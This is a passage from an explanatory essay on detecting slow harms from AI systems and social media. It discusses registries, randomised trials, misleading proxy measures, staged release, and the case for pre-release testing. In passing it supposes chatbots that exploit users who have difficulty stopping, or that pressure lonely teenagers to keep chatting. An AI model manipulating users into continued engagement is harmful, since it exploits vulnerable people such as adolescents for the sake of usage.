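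(9 × 0.02) / (9 × 0.02 + 0.7) ≈ 20 percent

This estimate is rough because it depends on one misjudged post. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more educated than the public, and some posts express fear of a harm that has not happened. Rowe and colleagues therefore treat the posts as early warnings. Investigators could add questions based on them to the next yearly interview.

Short randomised trials give better evidence of cause and take only a month or two. In 2018 economists paid some Facebook users to stay off the site for four weeks, and those users' well-being improved slightly. But a month without Facebook cannot undo any effects that years of use may have had. The trial also couldn't test a world without Facebook, because the participants' friends were still using it.

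**Early proxy measures** stand in for an outcome that takes too long to observe, but they can be badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but a randomised trial that counted deaths found that two of the drugs were killing patients, which the proxy had not captured. Of the 755 patients on those two drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

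Minutes of chatbot use could be a misleading proxy in the same way. Suppose a redesign cuts a teenager's use from 60 minutes a day to 45 but moves most of it to after midnight. Investigators who looked only at minutes would see an improvement while the teenager lost sleep, which is a risk factor for depression. They can reduce this danger by using several proxies and continuing to measure the final outcome in at least some people.

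**Staged release** means giving a new version to some users first and comparing them with the rest. If a provider randomly gave a million users the new version and kept another million on the old one, a month might be enough to reveal a 14 percent increase in an illness that normally affects 1 percent of people a year. This assumes that the increase begins at once and that the provider can learn who became ill, which it usually can't. If a harm takes five years to appear, few companies would hold back a release that long while competitors went ahead.

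### Harms that follow-up cannot address

Long-term follow-up is useless against sudden catastrophe. If someone used an AI system to make and release a deadly virus, the harm would be obvious within weeks, and yearly questionnaires could not stop it.

Follow-up can detect irreversible change but not repair it. Suppose hospitals relied on polyp detectors for thirty years and trained no one to find polyps without them. A study might show that this was a mistake only after the last doctors who could teach the skill had retired. Early results would help only if hospitals acted on them in time.

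Harm to a whole society is difficult to detect because there may be no unexposed group. The National Academies point out that in a population where everyone smokes, smoking could explain little about who gets lung cancer. The same problem could arise if AI harms people who never use it. Suppose employers stop hiring beginners because AI does their work, and unemployment among young people rises from 10 to 20 percent. Young people who use AI and those who don't would be equally affected, so a registry that compared them would find a relative risk of 1 and miss the harm.

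Researchers can sometimes compare places instead, as they did with Facebook and the colleges. ChatGPT reached much of the world at once, which rules out many such comparisons, but new laws may create others. The National Academies wanted researchers to follow adolescents in Utah after the state restricted their use of social media. If only some countries kept companion chatbots away from children, researchers could compare those countries with the rest, although the countries would differ in many other ways.

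### The case for prevention

Advocates of prevention would rather spend the money before release, before anyone is harmed. Parson argues that when the stakes are high and later control may be impossible, governments should act on incomplete knowledge, even if some rules prove too strict. They might restrict particular uses of a technology, or even some of the research behind it. Parson's example is the cheap gene-editing kit. If a government waits until thousands of hobbyists have one at home, it can no longer control the kits.

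For AI, Williams and Scurrell want independent experts to test systems before release, using simulated users of different ages. They point out that regulators do not let aircraft makers certify their own planes. They also propose design rules based on what is known about human development. For example, an AI system should not exploit users who have difficulty stopping, or take over a skill that a user is still learning. Such rules could protect the first users, whereas a follow-up study can help only later ones.

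Prevention is clearly the better choice against catastrophe. It also makes sense when a precaution takes little away from users, such as removing messages that pressure a lonely teenager to keep chatting. The case for prevention is weaker when a restriction may itself do harm. The National Academies worried that Utah's limits could cut some young people off from their sources of support. Williams and Scurrell also acknowledge that a fixed set of tests before release cannot detect dependence and loss of skill, because these build up over months.

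The two approaches also compete less for money than they may seem to. Ten years of contacts for the registry would cost about 0.3 percent of Meta's settlement with the states. Parson wants governments to tighten or loosen early rules as they learn more, and for slow harms they would have to learn much of that from follow-up. A government that barred under-16s from companion chatbots in 2027 would need to know how they were doing in 2032 before deciding whether to keep the ban.
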